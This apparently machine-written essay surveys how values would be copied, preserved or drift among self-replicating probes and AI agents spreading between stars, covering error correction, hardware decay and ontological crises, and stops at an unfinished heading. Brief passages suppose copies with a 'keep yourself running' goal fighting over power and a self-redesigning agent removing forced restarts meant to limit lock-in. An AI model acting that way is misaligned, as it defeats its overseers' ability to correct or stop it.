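# How values are passed on and changed when agents spread through space

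## Two ways of spreading and what each passes on

Interstellar expansion is the spread of a civilisation, or of machines and organisms it has made, from its home star to other stars and eventually to other galaxies. No one has tried it, so the research consists of calculations about what known physics permits. Much of it grew out of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that humans see no trace of other civilisations even though the galaxy is old enough for one to have crossed it many times over. Several of these papers also discuss whether the inhabitants of the farthest settlements, millions of years later, would still care about what the people who launched the first craft cared about.

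A civilisation can spread through space in two broad ways, which differ in how values are passed on and changed. In single-agent replication, it sends out copies of one agent, such as an AI system, and intends every copy to keep the same values. In autonomous spread, it founds settlements, or releases machines or living things, which then grow, reproduce and change without direction from the origin.

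*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) models how quickly probes could explore the galaxy, using a pure case of single-agent replication. It assumes that every probe is an exact copy of its parent, with no mistakes in building or programming, so all the probes choose their next star in the same way. This assumption keeps the model simple, but it isn't evidence that anyone could build such probes. Directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with living organisms, usually microbes, is an extreme form of autonomous spread.

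### What a descendant can inherit

Values are what an agent or society ultimately aims at or cares about, as distinct from what it believes or can do, so a settlement that finds a better way to grow food has not changed its values. Fidelity is how closely the values of a copy or descendant match those of its source. Value drift is change in values, over time or over generations, that the earlier holder did not choose. A selection effect changes which values are common because some holders spread or survive better than others, even if no holder changes its mind. For example, if one settlement in ten likes founding new settlements and the other nine do not, most settlements will share its outlook after a few rounds. A generation is one step of copying or founding, and a lineage is a chain of such steps from one founder.

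A descendant may inherit a stored text or program, a disposition to act in certain ways, and institutions that enforce rules from outside the agent. It can inherit one of these without the others. A machine can copy a text exactly and check the copy against the original, but a disposition shows only once the program runs or the child grows up, and it depends partly on the surroundings.

*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow 2012) describes a scheme with all three. The probes carry instructions. Every hundred years the outposts nearest to Earth must ask whether to continue, and if a thousand years pass without a positive reply, the whole network is told to build no more probes. That rule is an institution, and it works only as long as the outposts are disposed to ask the question and to stop building when no positive reply comes. The scheme could therefore fail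 even if the stored instructions were perfect.

Most proposals fall between exact copies and seeded microbes. A brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, can be copied like any other file. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that the connections of one human brain would take up about 100 terabytes, so a gram of diamond with data written into its atoms could in principle store the connections of everyone in Britain. But an emulation keeps learning, so identical copies would begin to differ once they ran in different places. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, suggests that exploring and settling would be the same thing for a civilisation made of such software, because the population would travel in the probes.

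Human settlements pass on less by exact copying. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson imagines a payload of genetic data, cultural records and the information needed to rebuild human bodies and minds on arrival. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) reviews a proposal for an AI system to grow people from embryos at the destination and raise them. The genomes and the cultural records might arrive intact, but the children's dispositions would come from an upbringing that no human has had, and they would have to build their institutions from nothing.

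A learning machine that adapts its behaviour may also change its aims. Hein and Baxter distinguish an "Explorer" probe, which carries out a predefined mission, from a "Philosopher", which devises its own research in unexplored conditions and may build replicas of itself. In their analysis, the Explorer's performance falls towards zero as its surroundings differ more from those it was trained for. A probe must therefore adapt to cope with an unfamiliar star system.

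Microbes pass on a tendency to grow and divide, but they carry no record of anyone's aims. If the senders wanted the galaxy to contain life, the microbes might fulfil that wish even if none of their descendants ever shared it.

### How a self-replicating probe works

A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, is an automated spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Wiley points out that exploring the galaxy this way is cheaper than building every machine at home, because the civilisation pays only for the first generation and the probes build the rest.

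The logic goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Hein and Baxter write it as I + A → B, where a constructor A follows instructions I to build a machine B. To reproduce, the constructor needs instructions that describe itself. It must also copy those instructions into the new machine, which could otherwise build nothing. The constructor therefore both follows the instructions and copies them without acting on them. The part of the program that sets the probe's aims reaches the offspring through this copying, so copying errors can affect the offspring's values as well as its hardware.

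*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), a concept for a craft that would replicate part of itself with current or near-term technology, lists what the probe must do: land on a celestial body, harvest material, manufacture its own systems, generate power, control the machinery, and then take off and navigate. Barlow imagines a payload of several machines: robots that explore and gather resources, and a "slow assembler" that refines those resources into components. The machines use the components to build a large factory, which makes new robots and assemblers. Barlow allows 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the departure of its offspring.

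Estimates of a replicator's mass differ by a factor of more than ten million. Armstrong and Sandberg take as their upper limit a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, whose replicator weighs 500 tons and takes 500 years to copy itself. Their own working figure is 30 grams. They base it on an analogy with an acorn, which weighs one gram and grows into a structure that makes more acorns. They also assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything nature does. The analogy makes a light replicator plausible but doesn't provide a design for one.

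A probe sent to another star has to make its own decisions, whatever its size. Hein and Baxter observe that signals there and back take years, so the probe could not wait for orders from mission control, as present-day probes can when they meet something new.

### Two generations or a thousand

The Milky Way has a radius of about 50,000 light years and contains some 250 billion stars, about 15,000 of them within 100 light years of Earth. Large galaxies are millions of light years apart. The number of generations a civilisation needs to fill this space depends mostly on how far one craft can travel before it has to stop and build another.

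Armstrong and Sandberg's plan makes the jumps as long as possible. It begins with automated machinery that takes Mercury apart and turns it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers further mining, so the job takes only about 31 years. The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as coilguns, that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. A far galaxy is about as easy to target as a near one, since the probe just coasts for longer with its contents inert. On arrival, the probe brakes with a rocket, lands, copies itself, builds a new swarm and launches more probes at the stars of its galaxy almost simultaneously.

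This plan reaches about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, about 762 million at 80%, and about 4.1 billion at 99%. With 30-gram replicators, the most energy-intensive version needs as much energy as the Sun emits in about six hours, which gives the paper its title. With 500-ton replicators, the launches could take up to 11,400 years. In either case, two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach nearly every star.

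The scheme matters for values because the chain is short. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that settlers who spread in short hops would evolve towards rapid expansion with no thought for what they used up. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that such evolution needs many generations, and that their plan may put at most two steps between the original culture and all its colonies. They add that the expansion would be easier to control centrally. Their point about evolution follows from the small number of steps, but their point about control is weaker. No order could reach a distant galaxy in less than millions of years, so the founders could control the colonies only through what they wrote into the probes before launch.

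The low count also depends on dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain of little more than a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe, so the plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy so that one should arrive. The number required rises exponentially with the density of such grains. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that if there were ten times as many large grains, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the group of 55 galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Probes may also have reason to stop on purpose, because the expansion of space slows a coasting craft. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe launched at half light speed gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years to accelerate again. A stop adds a generation if it involves building a new craft from local matter.

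In Barlow's plan, probes spread from star to star at 1% of light speed. The first go to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light years. Each outpost there sends probes up to 100 light years farther, and their outposts do the same. The front of exploration moves at v/(1 + vT/h), where v is the speed of the probes, T is the 1,000 years of building at each stop and h is the hop of 100 light years. This is 10/11 of the probes' speed, because each hop takes 10,000 years, ten times as long as the building. Exploring the galaxy takes around ten million years and, by Barlow's estimate, about 1,000 generations, the number of 100-light-year hops needed to cross a disc 100,000 light years wide.

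Distance determines these counts only if nothing reproduces on the way. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post responding to Armstrong and Sandberg, proposes ships that gather matter in flight, copy themselves while moving, and carry whole societies that keep thinking and doing research. One commenter doubted that the energy requirements could be met, because a ship must accelerate whatever it collects to its own speed. If such ships did work, a lineage could pass through many generations during a single crossing.

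The number of generations is also distinct from the number of copies. Wiley estimates that exploring the galaxy would take roughly one replication per star, on the order of 100 billion, and that total hardly changes whether the lineages are two generations long or a thousand. A larger total makes it more likely that at least one copy goes wrong, but how far a typical descendant has drifted from its source depends on the number of generations between them.

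### How long messages take, and where they stop

A question sent to one of Barlow's first outposts would be answered within 40 years, so the person who asked might live to hear the reply. A single message takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Olson writes in his essay that nobody at home should expect even a snapshot from the nearest large galaxy for at least 5 million years, since the probe must get there and the picture must come back.

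Within the Local Group such exchanges can go on indefinitely, because gravity holds its galaxies together. Farther out, the expansion of space limits how many messages can ever pass. Under the standard cosmological model this expansion is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach anything beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured to where galaxies are now, and counts about 20 billion galaxies within it. That number falls with time, and in about 150 billion years only the Local Group will remain within our reach. Other groups of galaxies will lose contact with one another at around the same time. Ord cautions that the model is not settled, and that these limits may not hold if a model without accelerating expansion replaces it.

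Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how this limits conversation. The table combines his counts of messages in both directions with the light-travel times.

| Between Earth and | One-way message at today's distance | Messages possible, ever |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest stars | about 4 to 20 years | no cosmic limit |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | about 2.5 million years | no cosmic limit |
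| NGC 300, just outside the Local Group | 6 million years | about 2,770 |
| The Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million years | about 70 |

Olson uses the horizon distance as a limit on the combined travel of probes and messages. While a probe travels a distance R at speed v, expressed as a fraction of light speed, light would cover R/v. Each message between the new colony and home adds another R, so a colony can take part in n messages only if R/v + nR is no more than the horizon distance. The most distant colonies reach this limit on the outward flight alone. Those that can still send one message home lie within 1/(1 + v) of the maximum distance, and so occupy the inner 1/(1 + v)³ of the final volume. As v approaches the speed of light, this fraction of the volume falls to one eighth. Olson therefore finds that, with fast probes, seven of every eight galaxies the civilisation eventually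 reaches can never send a message back.

The silent share approaches seven in eight as travel speed nears the speed of light. It is half at 26% of light speed, and the same formula gives about 70% at half light speed. By the same geometry, signals sent from home for some time after the launch can still reach most of the silent colonies, so the founders could keep sending instructions without ever hearing back.

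Whether anyone would settle such places depends on their values. Olson considers an agent that cares only about its home world and wants distant matter only for its use there. It would have no reason to expand beyond the distance from which messages can reach home. That limit would not apply if each settlement had its own reason to take the next galaxy. Drift in the settlements' aims would not stop the expansion either, as long as each still saw some value in continuing.

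### Generations against delay

Leaving aside the expansion of space, the light-travel time from the origin to a place equals the number of steps multiplied by the light-travel time of one step, so fewer steps mean a longer delay at each. Barlow's outermost colonies are about a thousand steps from Earth, but none is more than 100 light years from its parent, which can receive its report and return revised instructions within two centuries. Armstrong and Sandberg could put a colony one step from the Sun, but advice from home would take a billion years to reach it. Founders must therefore either give up supervision to keep the chain short or accept a long chain and trust every colony in it.

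Most of what can happen to values as agents spread depends on the number of generations and the delay. In each generation, agents can copy values incorrectly or reinterpret old instructions, and some lineages can outgrow others. The delay determines whether anyone can notice and correct a change before it spreads further.

When delays are long, what the founders settle before they leave matters a great deal. A guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, said that people will one day be too dispersed to coordinate, and might first want to work out some things that should be true for all their descendants. Ord calculates that delaying departure by a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, though this doesn't account for any rival who launches sooner.

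Neither number accounts for the time a settlement spends on its own after its founding. An isolated group of galaxies would have trillions of years before its stars went dark, and in that time a colony one step from its founders could change as much as a lineage a thousand steps long. Ord thinks values might drift so far over such spans that one would be tempted to call the result a new civilisation, and he finds it unclear whether that would generally be for better or worse.

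## Copying one agent exactly

In single-agent replication, whether distant copies share the founders' values depends, to begin with, on whether the agent's program survives storage and copying.

A stored program is a long string of bits, and physical damage, such as radiation striking a memory cell, can flip any of them. Hardware also decays on its own. Wiley notes that each bit in a computer's working memory is a small electric charge that leaks away, so the machine has to recharge it thousands of times a second. A self-replicating probe also builds the computer on which its offspring will run, and a badly made memory chip in that computer can corrupt a file that was intact when it left the parent.

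These errors add up when each probe is copied from the one before it, because it inherits the earlier errors and may add new ones. If each copy has a probability p of picking up an error, a chain of n generations stays error-free with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that probability is at least 97% for the two or three generations of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, about 37% for 100 generations, and about 1 in 23,000 for the 1,000 generations of Barlow's plan.

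Many copying errors would have no effect, and others would stop the probe from working. The errors that endanger values leave a probe that can still replicate but has different aims.

### Decay in the hardware

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argues that a line of probes could deteriorate and fail "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. He uses this possibility to explain why humans have found no alien probe in the asteroid belt. Machines cut, weigh, solder and weld with limited accuracy, so each probe differs slightly from the blueprint and then builds the next one with its own slightly inaccurate tools.

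He takes the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins, are themselves made of proteins, so each generation of ribosomes builds the next. In mathematical models from the 1970s, the error rate settles at a stable level if the ribosomes are accurate enough. Below a critical accuracy, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above the critical accuracy.

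To show what a catastrophe would do to a wave of probes, Kowald gives each probe a functional status S, which falls by the same proportion in every generation:

S(n) = qⁿ

Here n is the number of generations and q is a quality parameter below 1. The time T that a probe needs to copy itself rises as its status falls:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

S_d is the level at which replication stops altogether, and k sets the overall pace. Kowald chooses q = 0.95, so that each generation loses 5% of its function, and S_d = 0.1. With k = 425, replication takes about 500 years at the start. As S approaches 0.1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the copying time grows without limit. His formulas give these values:

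| Generation | Functional status | Years to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.60 | about 850 |
| 20 | 0.36 | about 1,640 |
| 30 | 0.21 | about 3,700 |
| 40 | 0.13 | about 14,900 |
| 44 | 0.105 | about 91,000 |
| 45 | below 0.1 | replication has stopped |

The stars in the model are 5 light years apart and the probes travel at 1% of light speed. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000 years. The expansion never gets past 225 light years, a distance that error-free probes would cover in 45,000 years.

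Kowald calls this a toy model because nobody knows enough about how self-replicating machines work to write a realistic one. In the model, any q below 1 guarantees decline, so it also leaves out the stable outcome that living cells reach. He accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but argues that they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy means more checks, more rejected parts and more equipment, all of which slow replication. Designers, who he estimates would live a few thousand years at most, would want results soon and settle for a probe that can explore the neighbourhood.

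That argument is weak against founders who want their values to reach other galaxies, because they are already planning far beyond anyone's lifetime. It also explains the Fermi paradox only if every civilisation makes the same choice. Kowald's limit restricts the number of generations, not the distance, so probes could travel 4,500 light years in 45 of Barlow's 100-light-year hops. A chain of 1,000 generations would stay above the threshold if each generation lost less than about 0.23% of its function. Even at Kowald's rate of 5%, three generations would lose only about 14% in total.

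In Kowald's model, the probes lose abilities but keep their aims, so a lineage that collapses this way still has its original values when it dies out. Manufacturing faults may not always be so harmless. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* raises the possibility that replicators could pass on information that bypasses their manufacturing instructions. For example, if a probe sized its offspring's parts by measuring its own worn ones, the wear would pass down the line, and checking the instruction file would not reveal it.

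### Stopping a faulty copy

In Wiley's account, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no wise civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers or to break every limit on their reproduction and turn the whole galaxy into more probes. They were replying to a 1980 paper by the physicist Frank Tipler, which had already proposed a safeguard. Tipler argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and can build restrictions so deeply into the machine that any mutant would fail to function. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough.

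A checksum is a short number that a machine computes from a file. The parent sends the number along with the program, and the offspring computes it again before starting up. If the two numbers differ, the offspring shuts down. With a well-designed 64-bit checksum, a random change would go undetected about once in 18 billion billion times.

Replicators can tolerate such strictness because they multiply. If each probe builds two copies and 1% of copies never work, the population still grows by a factor of 1.98 each generation. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) notes that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

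The check could fail if a fault disabled the comparison. It could also miss an error if a parent computed a new checksum from its own corrupted program, because the offspring's copy would match. Designers could prevent the second failure by having every generation carry the founders' original checksum, since a 64-bit number is far easier to protect than a whole program.

Wiley also compares the probes with the human body, which goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. That is 100,000 times the number of replications in a mission to every star in the galaxy, yet many people never develop a malignant tumour. Wiley concludes that, even without good engineering, the risk of a cancerous probe arising anywhere in the galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

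The comparison with cancer makes the probes look safer than they are. A body can destroy a cancerous cell from outside, but a faulty probe may be light years from the nearest healthy one and have only its own checks to stop it. Cancer also involves runaway growth, which is easy to notice, and a probe that copied itself at the normal rate while pursuing slightly different aims would not show that sign.

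Ellery divides the problem into genetic integrity, which concerns the program, and manufacturing integrity, which concerns the hardware. To protect the program, he proposes several layers of error detection and correction, together with a cap on the number of generations. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), Ellery models the cap on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. Telomeres get shorter each time a human cell divides, and after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. But cancer cells can produce an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, and keep dividing. Ellery finds that a generation counter in a machine would be vulnerable to the same kind of runaway replication. The counter therefore needs protection as much as the program does. A cap also limits how far the machines can spread. Fifty generations of Barlow's probes would end about 5,000 light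 years from home.

Ellery claims that genetic integrity also rules out Kowald's error catastrophe. Genetic integrity alone can't do this, because Kowald's probes decay even when every bit of their genetic information is intact. Manufacturing integrity is the better reply because it addresses the cause of the decay, though Ellery gives it only one sentence, which proposes precise measurement and calibration and cites a popular history of precision engineering. If a probe calibrates its tools against something that never wears, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, it doesn't need to inherit a ruler from its parent. Measurement errors then don't add up from one generation to the next.

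### Repairing a copy by majority vote

If a probe never starts because its program was miscopied, the founders' values are protected but the probe is lost. Error correction avoids this loss by recovering the original program. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes the standard methods as part of its argument that advanced AI could let institutions preserve almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

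The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority version. Suppose a probe carries five copies of its program, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption per generation. Before building an offspring, the probe compares the five and overwrites them all with the majority version. The vote can fail only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same generation. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the probability is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000. Over 100 generations, the chain has about a 99.9% chance of staying intact.

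| Copies in the vote | Chance of failure per generation | Intact after 100 generations | Intact after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | 97% | 74% |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 7 | about 1 in 3 million | 99.997% | 99.97% |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 30, so a modest increase in storage is enough for a very long chain. These failure rates are also overestimates, because they are calculated as if three damaged copies always lose the vote, even when the damage is in different places. A probe that votes separately on each bit could usually rebuild the original from five damaged copies.

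Error-correcting codes give the same protection with fewer bits than whole copies. They add check bits, each of which records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. A code devised by the mathematician Richard Hamming adds three check bits to every four data bits and can correct any single error among the seven. Majority voting among three copies would need twelve bits to guarantee the same.

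The noisy-channel theorem, which Claude Shannon proved in 1948, sets the limit on how little extra data such protection can use. Every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information. Below that rate, suitable codes can make the chance of error arbitrarily small, provided the messages are long enough. The same holds for storage, which amounts to sending a message to the future. If noise flips 1% of all bits at random, the maximum is about 0.92 bits of data for each bit stored, so in principle about 9% extra storage is enough, compared with 400% for five full copies. The theorem doesn't show how to construct the codes, but Forethought notes that the best existing ones come close to the limit.

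A running program also needs protection, because an error in one step feeds into all the later ones. In 1952, von Neumann described how to provide it by splitting the computation into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware, and passing the most common output to the next part. The chance of a wrong result at each step falls exponentially as the number of duplicates rises. To keep the overall error rate constant, a computation with w steps therefore needs only about log(w) duplicates per step, up to a constant factor, and the total work grows as w log w. If a computation grows from a million steps to a trillion, each step needs only about twice as many duplicates.

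All these methods depend on digital data. If a memory cell that should hold a 0 or a 1 drifts to 0.9, it can be reset to 1, because that is the only permitted value nearby. An analogue quantity isn't limited to a fixed set of values, so 0.9 might be correct. Almost all present AI systems are digital, and Forethought argues that digital machines can imitate analogue ones as precisely as anyone needs.

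A probe that has to make its own computer might not be able to copy an agent exactly. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* describes a self-replicating machine for the Moon that would print its electronics from local materials. Those materials allow only bulky vacuum tubes, so the machine would print its controller as an analogue neural network, while keeping its program in digital memory. Error correction would protect the stored program, but the printed circuit could still differ from one machine to the next.

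### When copies fail together

The vote among five copies works so well only because the errors are independent. Suppose that each copy still has a 1% chance of corruption per generation, but one error in ten comes from an event that damages all five copies in the same way. The vote then fails about once in 1,000 generations instead of once in 100,000. The chance that the chain is intact after 100 generations is about 90% instead of 99.9%, and after 1,000 it is about 37% instead of 99%. Adding more copies barely helps, because a shared fault would corrupt them too.

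Dung and Mai make a similar point about AI safety. Developers increasingly use several safeguards in case one fails, but the protection these provide depends on how likely they are to fail together. A probe's copies of its data could also fail together in many ways. The same parent makes all the probe's memory chips, perhaps with the same flaw, and one program reads and compares all the copies. Forethought gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and destroys every bit at once, so no code within that computer could save the data.

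Forethought's answer is to keep copies in many places and replace any that are damaged or lost. Large accidents are usually easy to notice, unlike a change in a few bits. Keeping many copies works well on Earth or within one solar system, but founders who send probes to other stars accept long delays in checking and replacing them. Neighbouring outposts in Barlow's plan could compare their files within about two centuries, soon enough to repair the errors that had built up. A probe on its way to a distant galaxy has nobody to compare files with, and if dust destroys the rest of its batch, it has to found the whole colony from the copies on board.

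### Keeping a petabyte for a billion years

Forethought expects the founders to store far more than a written creed. People today can't know what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology, because the text contains too little of their views. A stored mind, whether an emulated human or an AI system that had studied its founders at length, could answer such questions. The file would be large, and Forethought links to a calculation of the space needed to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years.

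The calculation assumes the error rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day, and a system that stores each bit several times and resets all the copies to the majority value once a day. A bit stored only once has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. With three copies, any given bit is almost certain to last, but a petabyte holds so many bits that about a million would still go wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte survives with a probability of about 99.99%.

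Protecting the data from larger accidents requires copies at separate sites. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and someone restores lost data within a day, the probability that at least one site is always working over a billion years is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for everything a civilisation recorded, but only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would need it.

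A reader prompted the calculation by objecting that any fixed amount of redundancy must eventually fail. The objection is correct, but a little more redundancy is enough to meet it. Over a trillion years, the fivefold vote would have about a one in ten chance of failing, while by the same arithmetic a sevenfold vote would have a chance of about five in a trillion.

The assumption of daily repairs is more demanding. The scheme needs power and a supply of new hardware, and error correction can't help once a whole disk has lost its magnetism. An archive in a settled system could meet these conditions, but Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast between galaxies for up to billions of years with their contents inert. At the error rate in the calculation, almost every bit would flip at least once on such a journey, and a vote at the end would produce only noise. The probe would need a far more durable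 medium, perhaps like the diamond that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, or enough power to switch on and repair itself on the way.

Error correction could preserve bad values as well as good ones, so others have looked for ways to defeat it. In *Digital Error Correction and Lock-In* (2025), alamerton, the founder of Formation Research, accepts that digital agents could keep their values unchanged indefinitely and proposes ways to stop them. One is to add random noise to a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while it runs, and another is to force regular restarts. The noise would probably make the system worse at everything, and an agent able to redesign itself could remove the restarts. Both proposals also require someone with access to the machine, which fits Forethought's view that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy a well-kept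 archive. An intruder who could edit every copy at once would cause the most extreme kind of correlated error.

Founders whose successors keep up the repairs could therefore preserve the record of an agent for as long as their resources last, but the agent's behaviour might still change. Forethought acknowledges that error correction ensures only that a program is stored and executed correctly, and that an agent which learns about its surroundings can change as a result of running its program correctly. Ellery and Eiben would prevent this in their lunar machines by fixing the weights before the machines start work. But their printed circuits vary, so each machine's weights need some adjustment for it to behave as intended, and Ellery and Eiben had hoped to leave out the ability to make that adjustment.

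## How exact copies can come to want different things

Suppose a civilisation sends one copy of an agent to the star Vega and another to the star Altair, and instructs both to protect people. Error correction works, so the two programs are still identical when they arrive. At Vega, the agent finds emulated humans who make copies of themselves for an afternoon's work and delete them in the evening. Some of the short-lived copies object, so the agent counts each one as a person and forbids the deletions. At Altair, the agent finds animals that live in swarms. No single animal can reason, but a swarm can hold a conversation, so the agent counts the swarm as one person and doesn't interfere when it sacrifices a few members. If both agents later met a team of emulations that deleted some of its members for the good of the team, the Vega agent would stop the deletions and the Altair agent would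 allow them.

Exact copies can come to want different things even when each runs its program correctly. Several processes can cause this, and some are much easier to prevent than others.

### Goals that refer to "me"

The word "here" means one place in London and another in Tokyo, and the meaning of a goal that refers to its holder likewise depends on who holds it. If the founders had added "and keep yourself running" to the instruction, the Vega agent would try to preserve the Vega agent and the Altair agent would try to preserve the Altair agent. Their files would be identical, but the two agents would have different aims from the moment they started, and could fight over a power supply that both needed.

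Human goals are partly of this kind. Forethought points out that copies of an emulated person could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a reason why emulations might prevent such conflict themselves. An emulation that cares only about its own future selves, and is about to split into two, cares equally about both. It would therefore do best if each of them also cared about the other, and it might train itself to have that concern before it split.

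The designers of a new AI system could state its goal without referring to the agent that has it, for example by asking it to keep at least one agent of its kind running. People who start from an emulated human can't do this, because nobody wrote that person's goals down.

### Goals mixed in with everything else

Human values, as Forethought describes them, seem to be spread across many rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought, so an experience that changes a habit may change a value too. By contrast, an agent that kept its goals in a separate file and consulted that file for every decision could learn about its surroundings without changing its goals.

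*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that value systems are too complex and too implicit to express as a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. Organisms evolved many mechanisms for telling good from bad, at different times and for different circumstances, and no single score can replace them. This suggests that founders who want to pass on human values in full detail would have trouble keeping them in a separate file, though an agent could still have a simple, explicit goal.

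Designers of AI systems could leave out some causes of value change. Hunger, ageing and social pressure alter what people care about, probably because such shifts helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. An AI system does not need these shifts. But new facts and arguments also change people's values, and an agent that ignored those would be useless.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found a small-scale case of agents applying what they had learned where it wasn't relevant. They gave AI agents stored memories of a user's general tendencies, such as impatience or care with money, and then set tasks to which those tendencies did not apply. In 105 scenarios, the memories distorted the settings that all eight models chose for software tools, with degradation rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The experiment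 tested conduct rather than ultimate aims, but an agent at Vega that had spent a century among thrifty clients might likewise begin to economise on protecting them.

### Goals whose terms lose their meaning

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers what happens when an agent changes its ontology, its model of what the world contains. If the goal refers to things in the old model, it may have no clear meaning in the new one, and the agent can't plan until it has resolved this. He calls the situation an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

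The concept of a person could become unclear in the same way. Founders who had only met minds with one body and one continuous life might define a person by those features. An agent that learned that minds can pause, split and merge would have to work out what the definition now covered.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. Let U₀ be the scores that the agent gives to states in its old model, and let φ(o | s) be the probability that a state s in the new model corresponds to a state o in the old one. The new scores are then

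U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U₀(o)

where the sum runs over all the old states. A computer searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction, chosen so that each model, when used through the translation, predicts the results of the other as closely as possible.

He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. The translation matches each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and splits the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end keeps its score of 1 and every other position stays at 0, as most people would expect.

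A goal about the inside of the corridor doesn't translate as neatly. Under the same map, an agent that had wanted to stand in the second position from the left would give a score of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the new middle one. The search also starts from random values, and de Blanc found that it could end at several different solutions. He reports the best of ten runs. Two identical agents could therefore translate the same goal differently if their searches started from different random numbers. The founders could prevent that by fixing the numbers in advance. However, de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models, so it can't yet handle a concept like "person".

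An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, because their form stays the same whatever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about the world and the inputs are only a proxy for it. For example, an agent whose goal was to see safe people might be content with recordings of them.

### The same rule in different surroundings

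The agents at Vega and Altair could disagree even if each kept its goal in a separate file and never changed its model of the world. "Protect people" leaves some cases open, and each agent decided them based on the examples it happened to meet. If the Vega agent had visited Altair first, it might have arrived at Vega believing that a group can be one person, and seen nothing wrong with the deletions.

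More detailed instructions help only in cases the founders foresee. The founders could instead send a stored mind that can answer new questions, but someone has to describe the situation to it. Forethought notes that a complex situation can be summarised in many ways, which might lead to different judgments.

It isn't clear that either agent has drifted, because the founders might have approved of both rulings if they had seen what the agents saw. Forethought gives three signs that an agent's values have drifted rather than responded properly to new information. The first is that the original values were stated so clearly that any sensible listener would see that they contradict what the agent now wants. The second is that a less-informed version of the agent, given a short and accurate summary of what the agent now wants, is confident that it breaks a rule it never wanted broken. The third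 is that the agent's judgment depends on something the agent itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The Vega and Altair agents would probably show this dependence on order if a different itinerary would have reversed their conclusions. This would show that their rulings were partly accidental, but not which ruling the founders should prefer. Relying on how a less-informed version of an agent reacts is riskier. A slaveholder might have been horrified by a summary of his great-grandchildren's views on slavery, but that would not have shown that their values had gone wrong.

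Forethought accepts that methods for preventing drift can also block changes that come from reflection, and hopefully many founders would want those changes. An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider any argument that made its agents disagree, or could halt philosophy altogether. Its values might then stay fixed even if they were incoherent, because nobody would examine them.

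### Resets, reference copies, checkers and a central interpreter

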